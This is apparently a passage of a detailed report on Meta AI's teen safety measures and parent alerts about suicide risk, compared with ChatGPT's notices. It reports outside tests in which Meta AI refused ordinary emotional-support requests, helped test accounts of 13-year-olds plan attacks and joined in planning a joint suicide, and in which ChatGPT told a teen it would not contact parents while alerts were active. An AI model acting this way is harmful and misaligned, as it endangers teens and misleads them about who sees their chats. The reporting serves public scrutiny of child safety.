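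The harm from a false alarm also depends on who receives the alert. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested and held overnight after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made to classmates. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Meta's chat alerts go to a parent, who can find out what happened before involving anyone else, so a cautious policy is easier to justify for Meta than for a school that might call the police. Chele Pierce, a counselor in the Vancouver district, sees some good even in false alarms because they give her a reason to meet students she might not otherwise meet.

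### How many teens have a supervising parent

The figures so far assume that every teen has a supervising parent whom Meta can alert. Suppose that only a fifth of the teens in the invented example have one, and that teens at risk are as likely to have one as other teens. With the cautious reviewer, only about 178 of the 1,000 real cases would then lead to an alert.

Of the rest, 800 involve teens whose parents have not set up supervision. The classifier misses about 20, and the reviewer wrongly dismisses about two. Even if the classifier and reviewers made no mistakes, the number of alerts would rise only from 178 to 200. If twice as many teens had a supervising parent, the number would rise to 356 with no change to the software.

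The real share of teens who use supervision is unknown. The best available figure comes from a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. According to people familiar with the matter, fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had turned on supervision by the end of 2022. That was almost two years before Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which gave younger teens a reason to agree to supervision.

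In April 2026, Meta said that the number of US teens enrolled in supervision had more than doubled since the previous year. *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens' Instagram algorithms* (Mathur, 2026) reported the same claim for Instagram the following month. Parents can learn little from this without a starting figure, because doubling could mean a rise from 3% to 6% of teens or from 10% to 20%. The rise is also in the number of supervised teens, so it could partly reflect growth in the number of Teen Accounts.

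An earlier case gives reason to treat such claims carefully. In 2021 Meta announced that more than 90% of teens who set reminders to take a break from Instagram kept them on. Only 1% or 2% of accounts used the reminders at all, and Mosseri admitted in court in August 2026 that Meta had not disclosed this, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. He said usage had since improved significantly and that Meta later turned the tools on by default in Teen Accounts. He could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed what share of teen accounts had parental controls turned on.

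Meta can't turn on supervision by default because both the parent and the teen have to agree to it, so enrollment depends on persuasion. On the day Meta announced the search alert, Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, urged parents across the state to enroll (Ohio Attorney General, *Yost Encourages Parents to Sign Up for Supervision Tools*, 2026). The new alerts may attract some parents, but they also give teens who want privacy another reason to decline.

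### False ages and second accounts

Parents can't supervise a teen's adult account, because Meta offers supervision only for users it treats as under 18. Meta's age-detection software is meant to find these teens, but Meta has not published how many the software misses.

In 2023, TikTok employees wrote in an internal chat that 85% of "teen" users were listed as 18 or older. The chat is among the company documents submitted to a US Senate hearing by Norring (2026), a campaigner whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill through Snapchat. The chat doesn't show how TikTok identified those users as teens, and Instagram's rate of false ages may be quite different.

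The documents Norring selected also include one from Meta in 2023 about a decision not to trigger age verification in certain cases because of "the potential revenue impact". She chose them to make a case against the companies, so her selection may leave out helpful context. But if Meta limited its checks for that reason, some teens kept adult accounts that a check might have uncovered.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that Instagram's attitude to users under 13 was "Don't ask, don't tell", according to Fortune (2026). Meta rejects the claims against it. The false age a child gives affects whether a parent can receive the chat alerts, because an 11-year-old who claims to be 14 gets a Teen Account that a parent can supervise, but one who claims to be 19 does not.

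Teens can also keep a second account. Norring's documents describe a Meta effort to encourage teens to create a "finsta", a secondary Instagram account that they often hide from their parents, and to teach them to switch between accounts. A parent setting up supervision can select only the profiles they know about. Callum could have a supervised account for family and school and another where his mother would never get an alert.

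### Other apps, other chatbots and code words

Meta's alerts cover only conversations with Meta AI, so they miss what a teen tells ChatGPT, a friend or a notes app. Bloom and colleagues found suicide-related text across many kinds of app. It was more frequent in social apps, but about 12% of it was in apps that probably don't involve talking to other people, such as web browsers, notes and YouTube. They didn't measure how much went to chatbots, so the share that goes to Meta AI is unknown.

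There are also gaps among Meta's own products, such as WhatsApp. Hutchinson describes topic insights and a stricter content setting for the separate Meta AI app, but this leaves it unclear whether the chat alerts apply there.

Shauna Pomerantz, a professor of child and youth studies at Brock University in Canada, thinks that kids are crafty and will use code words to avoid detection, even where the alerts apply. She still considers the measures a step in the right direction, because young people have used social media to discuss self-harm (Deschamps, 2026, *Meta to alert parents if their child discusses suicide with AI chatbot*).

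Phone data from Bloom and colleagues' study partly supports her. Teens used abbreviations and deliberate misspellings for suicide, and a word list adapted to teenage language outperformed unadapted lists. A classifier trained on adults' writing would miss some of these terms, and one trained on teenage slang would become outdated as the slang changed.

Code words are less useful with a chatbot than with friends, however. A teen who wants a helpful answer from Meta AI has to write something it can interpret, and a classifier built on a similar model could probably interpret it too. A teen determined to hide the conversation from a parent has easier options than a code, such as a chatbot the parent doesn't supervise. The alerts are more likely to catch teens who don't think about them while typing, or who half hope someone will notice.

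## What Meta AI tells teens and what else parents can control

Most teens on Instagram probably have no supervising parent for Meta to alert, so the chatbot's replies matter to more of them than the alerts do.

Several of Meta's measures for teens limit what the chatbot says. Topic insights show parents which subjects came up, and the chat alert warns them of danger.

| Measure | Job | Teens it covers |
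|---|---|---|
| Rules for replies about suicide and self-harm | Limits the chatbot | Everyone Meta treats as a teen |
| 13+ content setting | Limits the chatbot | Teen Accounts by default, though not yet in every country |
| Limited Content setting | Limits the chatbot further | Teens whose parents choose it |
| Withdrawal of AI characters | Removes a group of chatbots | Everyone Meta treats as a teen |
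| Topic insights | Show parents the subjects | Teens with a supervising parent |
| Chat alert | Warns parents | Teens with a supervising parent |

Most of the limits work without parents doing anything, but parents learn nothing from them. Parents see topic insights only if they open the dashboard, so the insights are little use in an emergency. Alerts reach parents who aren't checking the dashboard, but only after the teen has written something worrying. The limits can also interfere with the alerts, because a teen has less reason to keep typing when the chatbot refuses to talk about suicide, which leaves the classifier and the reviewer with less to judge.

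### Rules for replies about suicide

In late summer 2025, after a leak of its internal chatbot guidelines, Meta announced that its chatbots would stop discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teens and direct them to helplines instead. NDTV's *Meta To Block AI Chatbots From Talking About Suicide, Self Harm* includes a statement that Meta had designed its AI products from the start to "respond safely" to such prompts, so the earlier approach apparently allowed some conversation. Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, welcomed further safety measures but said products should be robustly tested before release.

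By mid-2026, Meta was telling parents on its help page that Meta AI "will not engage" with teens on suicide, eating disorders, or sexual and romantic topics, and would point to help when appropriate. A tip on the same page is broader, listing mental health in general as a subject on which the chatbot offers outside resources instead of a chat. Taken literally, that would include a teen's anxiety about an exam.

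In July, Meta said it wanted Meta AI to acknowledge teens' feelings when directing them to support, and not to shut the conversation down too abruptly.

These statements are compatible if "not engage" means that Meta AI won't discuss suicide as a subject but may still respond kindly to the person who raised it. In reply to Callum's sentence about not being around much longer, a chatbot that followed the help page to the letter might say that it can't talk about this and give him a helpline number. One that followed the July aim might add, still without discussing suicide, that the quarrel sounds painful and ask whether there is an adult at home he could talk to tonight.

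The difficulty comes if Callum replies that he can't tell his mother because she would only worry. If Meta AI responds to that, it is hard to claim that it isn't engaging. If it just repeats the helpline number, it has more or less ended the conversation. Meta hasn't published a rule for this second reply. In a November 2025 statement printed in Education Week (2025), a spokesperson said Meta trains its AIs not to engage in "age-inappropriate discussions" of self-harm and suicide with teens, which implies that some discussions are appropriate. This statement probably reflects what Meta now wants better than the help page does.

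There is a good case for the July approach, because a teen who has told nobody else and gets a refusal may decide that speaking up was a mistake.

The case against continuing the conversation is that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as it goes on. After testing Meta AI and three rivals in late 2025, Common Sense Media asked AI companies to fix this problem and to stop encouraging mental-health conversations of any kind. If the companies couldn't address the chatbots' limitations, the group wanted them to disable mental-health uses for teens entirely. A brief exchange that ends with the teen contacting a person might satisfy both sides, but Meta hasn't said how long Meta AI should keep talking.

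### The clinicians' review and the expert councils

Meta based its July changes on a review by more than 75 clinicians who specialize in teen mental health. They read Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and commented on whether the responses were appropriate for teens, what worked well and what Meta could improve.

Meta named only two resulting changes, the acknowledgement of feelings and the less abrupt ending. It said it was still working on both, so a teen who wrote to Meta AI on the day of the announcement may have received the old kind of reply.

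The announcement contains no results from the review. The most useful figure would be the share of responses that the clinicians judged appropriate, which would indicate how well the chatbot had been responding to teens until then. Meta also doesn't say what the prompts were, how often the clinicians disagreed, or whether they saw the revised responses. Without a second round, a review like this can't establish that Meta has fixed the bad responses it identified.

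In Meta's announcement, Ji-yeon Lee, a US-licensed psychologist and professor of counseling psychology at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in South Korea, endorses the clinicians' review. She writes that its rigor struck her, and that it covered the wider context of a conversation, suitable follow-up and differences in risk among high-risk situations. Meta's own description mentions only prompts and responses, while hers suggests that the clinicians considered exchanges of several messages. But she describes how the review worked, not what it found. Meta chose the quotation and doesn't say whether she was one of the reviewers.

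In April 2026 Meta introduced an AI Wellbeing Expert Council, which combines members of its existing advisory groups on suicide and self-harm, youth and body image with new members who specialize in responsible AI. The new members come from institutions including the National Council for Suicide Prevention and the universities of Michigan, Texas and Southern California. Meta's teams meet the council regularly, and its members commented on topic insights before the launch. Meta describes their role as giving input and feedback. It mentions no power to delay a product, and parents have no way of knowing whether the council has ever objected to one.

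### Content settings

Most questions teens ask Meta AI have nothing to do with suicide, and the 13+ setting is the main limit on how it answers them. Meta drew on the criteria for films suitable from age 13 and on feedback from parents. It aims to keep Meta AI from giving teens any answer that would feel out of place in such a film. The chatbot should therefore refuse sexual or romantic conversations and recipes for alcoholic drinks, and it has stricter guidelines on profanity and risky stunts.

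*With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that Meta used the American film rating "PG-13" when it announced the setting in October 2025. In May 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the rating system, Meta added a note that the association had not worked on the setting and doesn't endorse it.

The comparison with films has limits. A ratings board watches a finished film, but nobody can check Meta AI's answers in advance because it writes a new one for every question. As of early October, the standard also didn't yet cover Meta AI's answers in Japan, where Meta planned to introduce it, according to CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site.

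Parents who want something stricter can choose Limited Content, which makes Meta AI decline a broader range of prompts. Meta announced the setting for Instagram in October 2025 and extended it to Meta AI in July 2026. Since October, parents have also been able to apply it to the separate Meta AI app, either in the app or through Family Center.

Meta hasn't listed the additional prompts, so a parent can't tell whether, for example, the chatbot would still answer a question about panic attacks. A parent may choose the strictest setting out of worry about a teen's mood, and the chatbot could then be less likely to discuss it with the teen.

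Limited Content is the strictest setting, because parents can't turn Meta AI off. Ortutay reported in October 2025 that Meta would let parents turn off AI characters but would keep the assistant available for information and education. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reproduces a Washington Post headline from earlier that year about the lack of an off switch. Meta's April and July 2026 announcements don't add one. A supervising parent can still block Meta AI at certain hours by blocking the whole app.

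### The withdrawal of AI characters

Meta has restricted teens' use of its AI characters more than their use of its assistant. Besides the promised off switch, its 2025 plan would have let parents block particular characters and get some insight into their teens' conversations with them. Meta paused teens' access to the characters in January 2026, before parents had any of these controls. The pause applies to anyone who gave Meta a teen birthday, and to people who say they are adults but whom its software flags as suspected teens. Mosseri and Wang promised that the parental controls will come with the new version of the characters.

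According to the help page, Meta has for now removed the entry points to AI Studio, its section for AI characters, from teens' accounts. Removing a chatbot is more reliable than adjusting its answers because it doesn't depend on the chatbot getting each reply right. But like Meta's other teen measures, it doesn't protect teens whom Meta mistakes for adults.

Josh Golin, executive director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thought in October 2025 that Meta's new teen restrictions were meant to forestall legislation and reassure parents. He may have been right, but three months later Meta went beyond its promise to let parents block teens' access to its AI characters and withdrew the characters from all teens.

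### What a topic label shows and what an alert shows

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told a US Senate committee that seven in ten teens use chatbots but that only 37% of those teens' parents know (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). A supervising parent can at least learn from topic insights that their teen uses one.

Meta sorts a teen's prompts into 16 broad topics, such as "School", "Relationships" and "Technology", and shows the parent up to ten of them. On Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, the list covers only what the teen asked in that app. Very short messages may produce no topic. Meta launched the feature in April in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, promising a worldwide release within weeks, but parents in Japan did not get it until October.

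When a parent taps on a topic, Meta displays all the subtopics under it, whichever one the teen raised. For "Health and Well-being", Meta's help page lists physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A parent who doesn't know that the list is always the same could see "substance use" and suspect drugs when the teen had asked about a sprained ankle.

Suppose Callum's mother checks his topics on a Sunday. Meta's published examples suggest roughly how it would label four things he might have typed that week.

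| What Callum typed | Likely topic | Chat alert? |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a sprained ankle take to heal? | Health and Well-being | No |
| Why have I felt empty for weeks? | Health and Well-being | Perhaps not, unless he also hints at harming himself |
| How do I apologize to a friend? | Relationships | No |
| It doesn't matter, I won't be around much longer | Relationships, or none | Possibly |

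His mother can't tell from the list whether he brought up his ankle or weeks of feeling empty, and only the emptiness should worry her. His remark about not being around much longer might not add a topic, because his question about the apology would already have put "Relationships" on the list.

A mother who gets a chat alert would learn that something her son wrote suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but not that it came up in a chat about a friend. If she then saw "Relationships" among his topics, she might think to ask about his friends first. That would be a guess, because the label could come from a different chat. Meta also sends no alert when a teen is deeply unhappy but writes nothing that suggests self-harm, so the parent may only ever see the topic "Health and Well-being".

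To help parents use the list, Meta worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center, a US research group, on 11 questions for starting a conversation about AI, each with advice on how to ask it. The advice is to look at the topics together with the teen and try not to react with alarm if something sensitive comes up. One question is whether the teen has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a real person. That question gives a teen who has been confiding in Meta AI a chance to say so before anything leads to an alert.

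### Independent tests in 2025

Common Sense Media published the most detailed outside test of Meta AI on 28 August 2025, before nearly all of the measures described above. Using accounts that presented them as teens, the testers talked to Meta AI and the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app about self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, sex and hate speech. Torney told the Senate committee that Common Sense Media does such testing with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation.

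In some chats, testers said outright that they were harming themselves, and the chatbot gave them no crisis resources. In at least one, it took part in planning a joint suicide. Yet it answered some ordinary requests for emotional support or advice about friendships with "Sorry, I can't help".

The testers also examined the notes that Meta AI keeps about a user for later conversations. One tester posed as a girl with signs of an eating disorder and mentioned that she loved her sister and liked history class. The notes omitted these details but included her extreme weight loss, which the chatbot then brought up again.

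Common Sense Media found that Meta AI sometimes responded well, by showing concern, giving crisis resources or supporting teens who had questions about their sexuality or gender. The organization still rated the risk unacceptable and recommended that nobody under 18 use the chatbot. Its chief executive, James Steyer, called for Meta to rebuild the system completely (Common Sense Media, 2025).

The assessment gives examples that establish these failures happened, but no rates. It often treats Meta AI and the AI characters together, and Meta has since withdrawn the characters from teens and moved Meta AI to a newer model. The findings therefore don't reliably show what a teen would experience today, but they explain much of what Meta did next. Common Sense Media had asked for human review of sensitive conversations and more oversight for parents, and Meta's 2026 measures provide some of both.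 Meta did not follow the main recommendation, which was to remove Meta AI for under-18s until it had rebuilt the safety systems.

In a second test, in November 2025, Common Sense Media tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on a range of mental-health conditions, using teen accounts with parental controls where possible. It judged all four unsafe for young people with conditions such as anxiety, depression and bipolar disorder. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, the chatbots did better in brief exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly. This is a concern for teens like Callum, who never uses the word "suicide".

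Meta replied that the testing took place before it introduced updates for teens, and that it trains its AIs to connect teens with expert resources and support. The point about timing may be fair, but only a newer test can show whether the updates worked.

### Tests in 2026

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published one such test in March 2026, though it covered violence, not self-harm. They set up accounts for two 13-year-olds, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and asked ten chatbots for help planning attacks. Across more than 700 responses, Meta AI and Perplexity helped in nearly every interaction, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

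The result predates Meta AI's current model, and Meta AI might have handled suicide better, since Meta had a specific rule for it. But the result still makes it harder to accept on trust that the 2025 updates made the chatbot safe for teens.

There appears to be no published independent test of how Meta AI has responded to teens about suicide since the July changes. Common Sense Media now does its testing through a Youth AI Safety Institute, whose four latest evaluations in August 2026 covered Google Search, mental-health apps, Claude and Grok. In October it added *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT, and used accounts linked to a parent's account. The same method would work for Meta AI and could check its replies and parent alerts together.

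In September 2025, Ryan McBain, a RAND Corporation researcher who led a study of how three other chatbots answer questions about suicide, called parental controls from Meta and OpenAI encouraging but incremental. He said that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public still depends on companies to regulate themselves (DRG News, 2025).

Meta's contractors posed as minors and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about suicide, drugs, eating disorders and other sensitive subjects, according to a WIRED investigation summarized in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026). Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking. If the contractors also asked Meta AI the same questions, the company already has results that would help parents compare the chatbots.

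## How ChatGPT and other chatbots alert families

OpenAI began notifying parents about their teens' conversations with ChatGPT in September 2025, more than nine months before Meta did so for Meta AI. The two systems work in much the same way, but there is more evidence about how OpenAI's performs, because outside testers have tried to trigger its notices.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, they alleged that the chatbot had coached their son, even though it had also given him links to expert help.

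On 26 August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises weighed heavily on the company. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month, including a notice to parents when ChatGPT detects that a teen is in "acute distress". *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit* (Yu, 2025) linked the controls to the Raines' lawsuit. OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the plan.

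### Linking a parent's account to a teen's

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. As with Meta's supervision, both sides have to agree. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either the parent or the teen can send an invitation by email or phone number, which the other has to accept. A teen can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Either can end the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teen does. Notices are on by default, and the parent can choose to get them by text message, email or push notification.

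Teens can avoid ChatGPT's alerts to parents fairly easily. Consumer Reports noted that they can open a second account with a different email address or use ChatGPT without logging in, which leaves no account to link.

OpenAI has described "encouraging engagement from families" with the controls. This description gives parents even less information than Meta's statement that the number of supervised US teens had more than doubled.

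### What triggers a notice and who reviews it

OpenAI's software looks for prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern. A small team of specially trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress, and OpenAI notifies the parent if they find any.

*Introducing parental controls* (2025) described human review on the day OpenAI's notices began, though some coverage of Meta's July launch wrongly treated this step as something only Meta does. If anything, OpenAI's commitment is firmer, since Meta has promised human review only while it improves its detection.

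OpenAI, like Meta, needs reviewers because real cases are rare. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). At that rate, software that wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would raise at least six false alarms for every user who showed such signs.

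Judging by OpenAI's published wording, its reviewers seem to apply a higher bar for alerting parents than Meta's do. Suppose Callum had told ChatGPT that he wouldn't be around much longer. A reviewer looking for acute distress might well find none in one sulky sentence and send no alert. Meta's reviewer has to alert his mother if his intent is unclear. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms, because it considers alerting a parent better than staying silent.

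But OpenAI's notices cover more subjects than Meta's. In July 2026, on the day Meta announced its chat alert, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) extended them to cases where the company deactivates a linked teen's account over violent threats or acts of violence. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced notices about eating disorders, which went live on 10 September. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and restrictions that OpenAI turns on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software judges to be under 18.

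### What the parent is told

Parents can't read the conversation on either service. Outside testers received notices from ChatGPT that named the child and gave the general subject. One reported a prompt that "may be related to suicide or self-harm", and the other mentioned behaviors that may be associated with disordered eating. A parent can therefore tell an eating problem from a risk of self-harm, but not self-harm from suicidal thoughts.

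Neither notice gave the time of the conversation. A parent who reads one at breakfast can't tell whether their teen wrote the message ten minutes ago or the previous afternoon, so it's harder to decide whether to check on them immediately or wait until after school.

OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it had committed to sending notices in less than an hour once the accounts are linked (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Meta has not published such a target.

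### If OpenAI can't reach a parent

About two weeks before the notices began, *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said OpenAI might involve law enforcement in a rare emergency if it couldn't reach a parent. When the notices launched, OpenAI was still working out when and how to do this. In August 2026, its help page for parents warned that notices are no substitute for emergency services, but gave no procedure for contacting those services.

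It is also unclear what would count as failing to reach a parent. A parent's phone may be off when a text message is sent, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it waits for a reply, sends a second notice or calls.

### An independent test of ChatGPT's notices

The best evidence on whether these notices arrive is *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm. Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each one to a parent account, and posed as four invented teens in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none led to a notice, although all of them included explicit disclosures.

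Two longer tests did produce some. Both used an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent.

| | Before the August launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Notices received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

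The three-day delay and the lack of notices on the new accounts are more worrying than the total of two notices from 450 prompts. The prompts covered many conditions, including some that the notices aren't meant to cover, and a parent needs one timely warning, not 251. OpenAI also didn't repeat either of the later notices as the conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders continued, so a parent who missed the first would not have received another.

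OpenAI disputed the findings in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), saying that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notices can go out, and later added this to a help article. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It didn't publish how many were in each group, which would have helped readers judge OpenAI's objection.

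OpenAI gave the press a slightly different explanation, saying that linking itself can take several hours because the company first checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teen to the wrong adult. But the testers had linked every account before they began chatting. The delay can explain their result only if notices stay inactive for a while after the accounts appear to be linked. In that case, a parent who sets up the controls because of a bad evening may get no warnings that night.

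The institute concluded that notices seem to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teen who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without a parent getting a notice. The test can't establish this, though, because the accounts that produced notices had longer histories but were also paid and had been linked for longer. A better test would use accounts that had been linked for weeks and contained only homework.

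Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. It also advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and Torney called them a good starting point when they launched. These ties are less of a concern because the assessment was not favorable.

The testers also found that ChatGPT told a teen it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked and notices were on. Even if the chatbot doesn't send the notices itself, a teen would reasonably take this as a promise that the conversation was private.

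When no notice is sent, the chatbot's reply is the only safeguard. ChatGPT offered a crisis or medical resource for 88% of the suicide and self-harm prompts that called for one, both before and after the August launch. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%.

OpenAI has published no figures that would let outsiders check its notices to parents. It released a report on teens' use of ChatGPT on the same day as the institute's assessment. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) summarized the report's main findings, including that fewer than 2% of teens use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Such figures don't show how often OpenAI warns parents or how often those warnings are justified.

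### Character.AI, Gemini and mental-health apps

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personas, introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Axios called them similar to OpenAI's, but that doesn't establish that they included alerts about suicide. In October 2025, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, which would remove most of the conversations that an alert could cover. There also isn't enough evidence to say whether parents get a comparable alert from Google's Gemini.

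Some specialized services respond faster than ChatGPT or Meta AI is known to. When the institute tested AI mental-health apps designed for teens, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is harder to miss than a push notification and lets the parent ask questions. Such calls would be much harder to provide for a chatbot with a billion users, most of whom use it for other purposes.

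### Barring minors

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use its chatbot, Claude. Najib and Dunn reported that the company has systems to detect users who may be minors and disables their accounts. Because it doesn't allow minors, it has no reason to build a family alert.

A ban avoids false alarms and doesn't depend on parents setting up supervision, but it relies heavily on detecting age. Teens who get past the age check use a product meant for adults, with no parent linked to the account. The check also cuts off the teens it catches from the chatbot, perhaps in the middle of a difficult conversation.

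OpenAI argues against a ban, comparing it to asking an earlier generation to avoid search engines until they turned 18. It says nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The institute still wants OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT until independent tests show that its protections work.

OpenAI also has to identify teens to apply its teen protections. Its software estimates age from signals such as the topics a user discusses and the times of day they are active. The institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers in about 1,000 prompts over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched an account to the teen version. Anthropic's software may do better or worse.

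### Differences that affect safety and privacy

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who must opt in | Parent and teen | Parent and teen |
| Trigger | A chat that suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm | Acute distress involving self-harm; signs of disordered eating; a ban over violence |
| Human review | Every flagged chat, while Meta improves its detection | Trained reviewers assess self-harm and violence flags |
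| Content of the notice | Possible risk and expert resources; no chat text | Type of concern and, for self-harm, support resources; no chat text |
| Target time | None published | Under an hour after linking is complete |
| Contact with emergency services | In development as of July 2026 | Possible if OpenAI can't reach a parent; no published procedure |
| Published results | None | None from OpenAI; one independent test |

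The most important differences for safety are the trigger and the time limit. Meta's lower threshold should catch more teens who only hint at suicide, but also cause more false alarms. OpenAI's one-hour target would matter most to a teen at imminent risk, provided that OpenAI meets it. Both companies emphasize that they use human review and withhold the chat from parents.

Meta tells parents more about ordinary conversations through its topic insights, which have no equivalent in OpenAI's parental controls. But OpenAI's notices can alert parents to an eating disorder that a teen on Instagram could still keep private.

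Neither company lets a teen choose someone other than a parent or guardian to receive the notice. OpenAI does offer adults that choice through a feature called Trusted Contact. It tells the chosen person that the user may have discussed suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern, but doesn't share the chat. A 17-year-old who is afraid of the linked parent can't choose an aunt instead. The teen can only unlink the accounts, and OpenAI then notifies that parent.

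## Teen confidentiality against parental notification

People who work on child safety disagree about whether a company should tell parents something that their teen has chosen not to share. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely defends the alerts in a statement that Meta included in its announcement. He accepts that teens have a right to privacy but argues that parents need to know if their teen may be at risk of self-harm, and he says Meta has "struck the right balance".

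In February, Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation said of Meta's search alert that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and would leave parents panicked and badly prepared for the conversation, according to DESIblitz, a British Asian web magazine. Molly Russell's family set up the charity after she died in 2017, aged 14, having viewed suicide and self-harm material on Instagram and other platforms. Meta's human review of flagged chats addresses part of Burrows's concern, but a chat with Meta AI can also be far more personal than a search.

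Burrows agrees that every parent would want to know, but he doubts that telling them in this way does more good than harm. There is some evidence on this question.

### Privacy, confidentiality and secrecy

Privacy is control over who learns about your life. Confidentiality is the duty a person takes on, when someone confides in them, not to share the information, apart from exceptions that both understand. Secrecy is deliberately hiding something. A teen who keeps a diary in a drawer has privacy. If she tells a therapist what is in it, the therapist owes her confidentiality. If she hasn't slept for a week and tells her father she has never felt better, she is keeping a secret.

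An alert always reduces a teen's privacy, but it breaches confidentiality only if somebody has promised the teen confidentiality. Meta never promised to keep signs of suicide risk from parents. But it tells families that parents can't see a teen's chats with Meta AI, and a 14-year-old could easily take that as a promise to keep everything in them private.

| Who hears it | What a teen can reasonably expect |
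|---|---|
| Therapist | Confidentiality with an exception for serious danger, which the therapist explains beforehand |
| Helpline | Confidentiality in most cases, though many services will send help if a life is in immediate danger |
| Friend | No formal duty; the friend may keep quiet or tell an adult |
| Meta AI | Software scans the chat, a reviewer may read it, and a supervising parent may get an alert |

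Teens disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm most often to friends, who seldom involve anyone else. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) cites a study in which only 12% of friends who heard such a disclosure suggested telling an adult.

### How clinicians limit confidentiality

Therapists usually promise teens confidentiality except in cases of serious danger, and they explain this exception at the start. Teens then know what may follow when they decide what to say. *A Matter of Trust*, an interview study of young patients at a Vienna clinic, cites earlier research in which minors who knew the limits of confidentiality were more accepting of treatment and more likely to stick with it.

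If the teen later mentions suicide, a therapist would normally ask how often the thoughts come and whether there is a plan. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis et al., 2021) recommends that, when the risk is moderate, the therapist and teen decide together what to tell a parent. If the risk is high and imminent, the therapist may have to tell the parent even if the teen does not agree.

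Clinicians differ on when to tell a parent about a teen's suicide risk. According to *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022), psychologists in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom have no legal duty to report a suicide risk unless the danger is immediate and specific and only reporting can avert it. Many would tell a parent well before that point. In a 2002 survey described by Fox and colleagues, pediatric psychologists rated telling a parent "somewhat ethical" if a teen had thought about suicide once, several months earlier, and ethical under almost all circumstances if the thoughts had come daily for the past year.

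Meta's procedure leaves out most of this. A notification that Callum may have seen weeks earlier is a much weaker warning than a therapist's explanation at the start of a first session. He also has no say in what his mother hears. A Meta reviewer who is unsure alerts the parent, and can't ask the teen another question first, as a therapist could.

A teen's consent to supervision is weak evidence that they would want a parent to hear of a crisis, though Meta could cite Callum's consent in reply. Many families linked their accounts before July, when there was no chat alert to agree to. Teens under 16 also need a supervising parent to get looser settings, so they may consent for that reason.

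### The case for notifying parents

The argument for the alerts has four premises.

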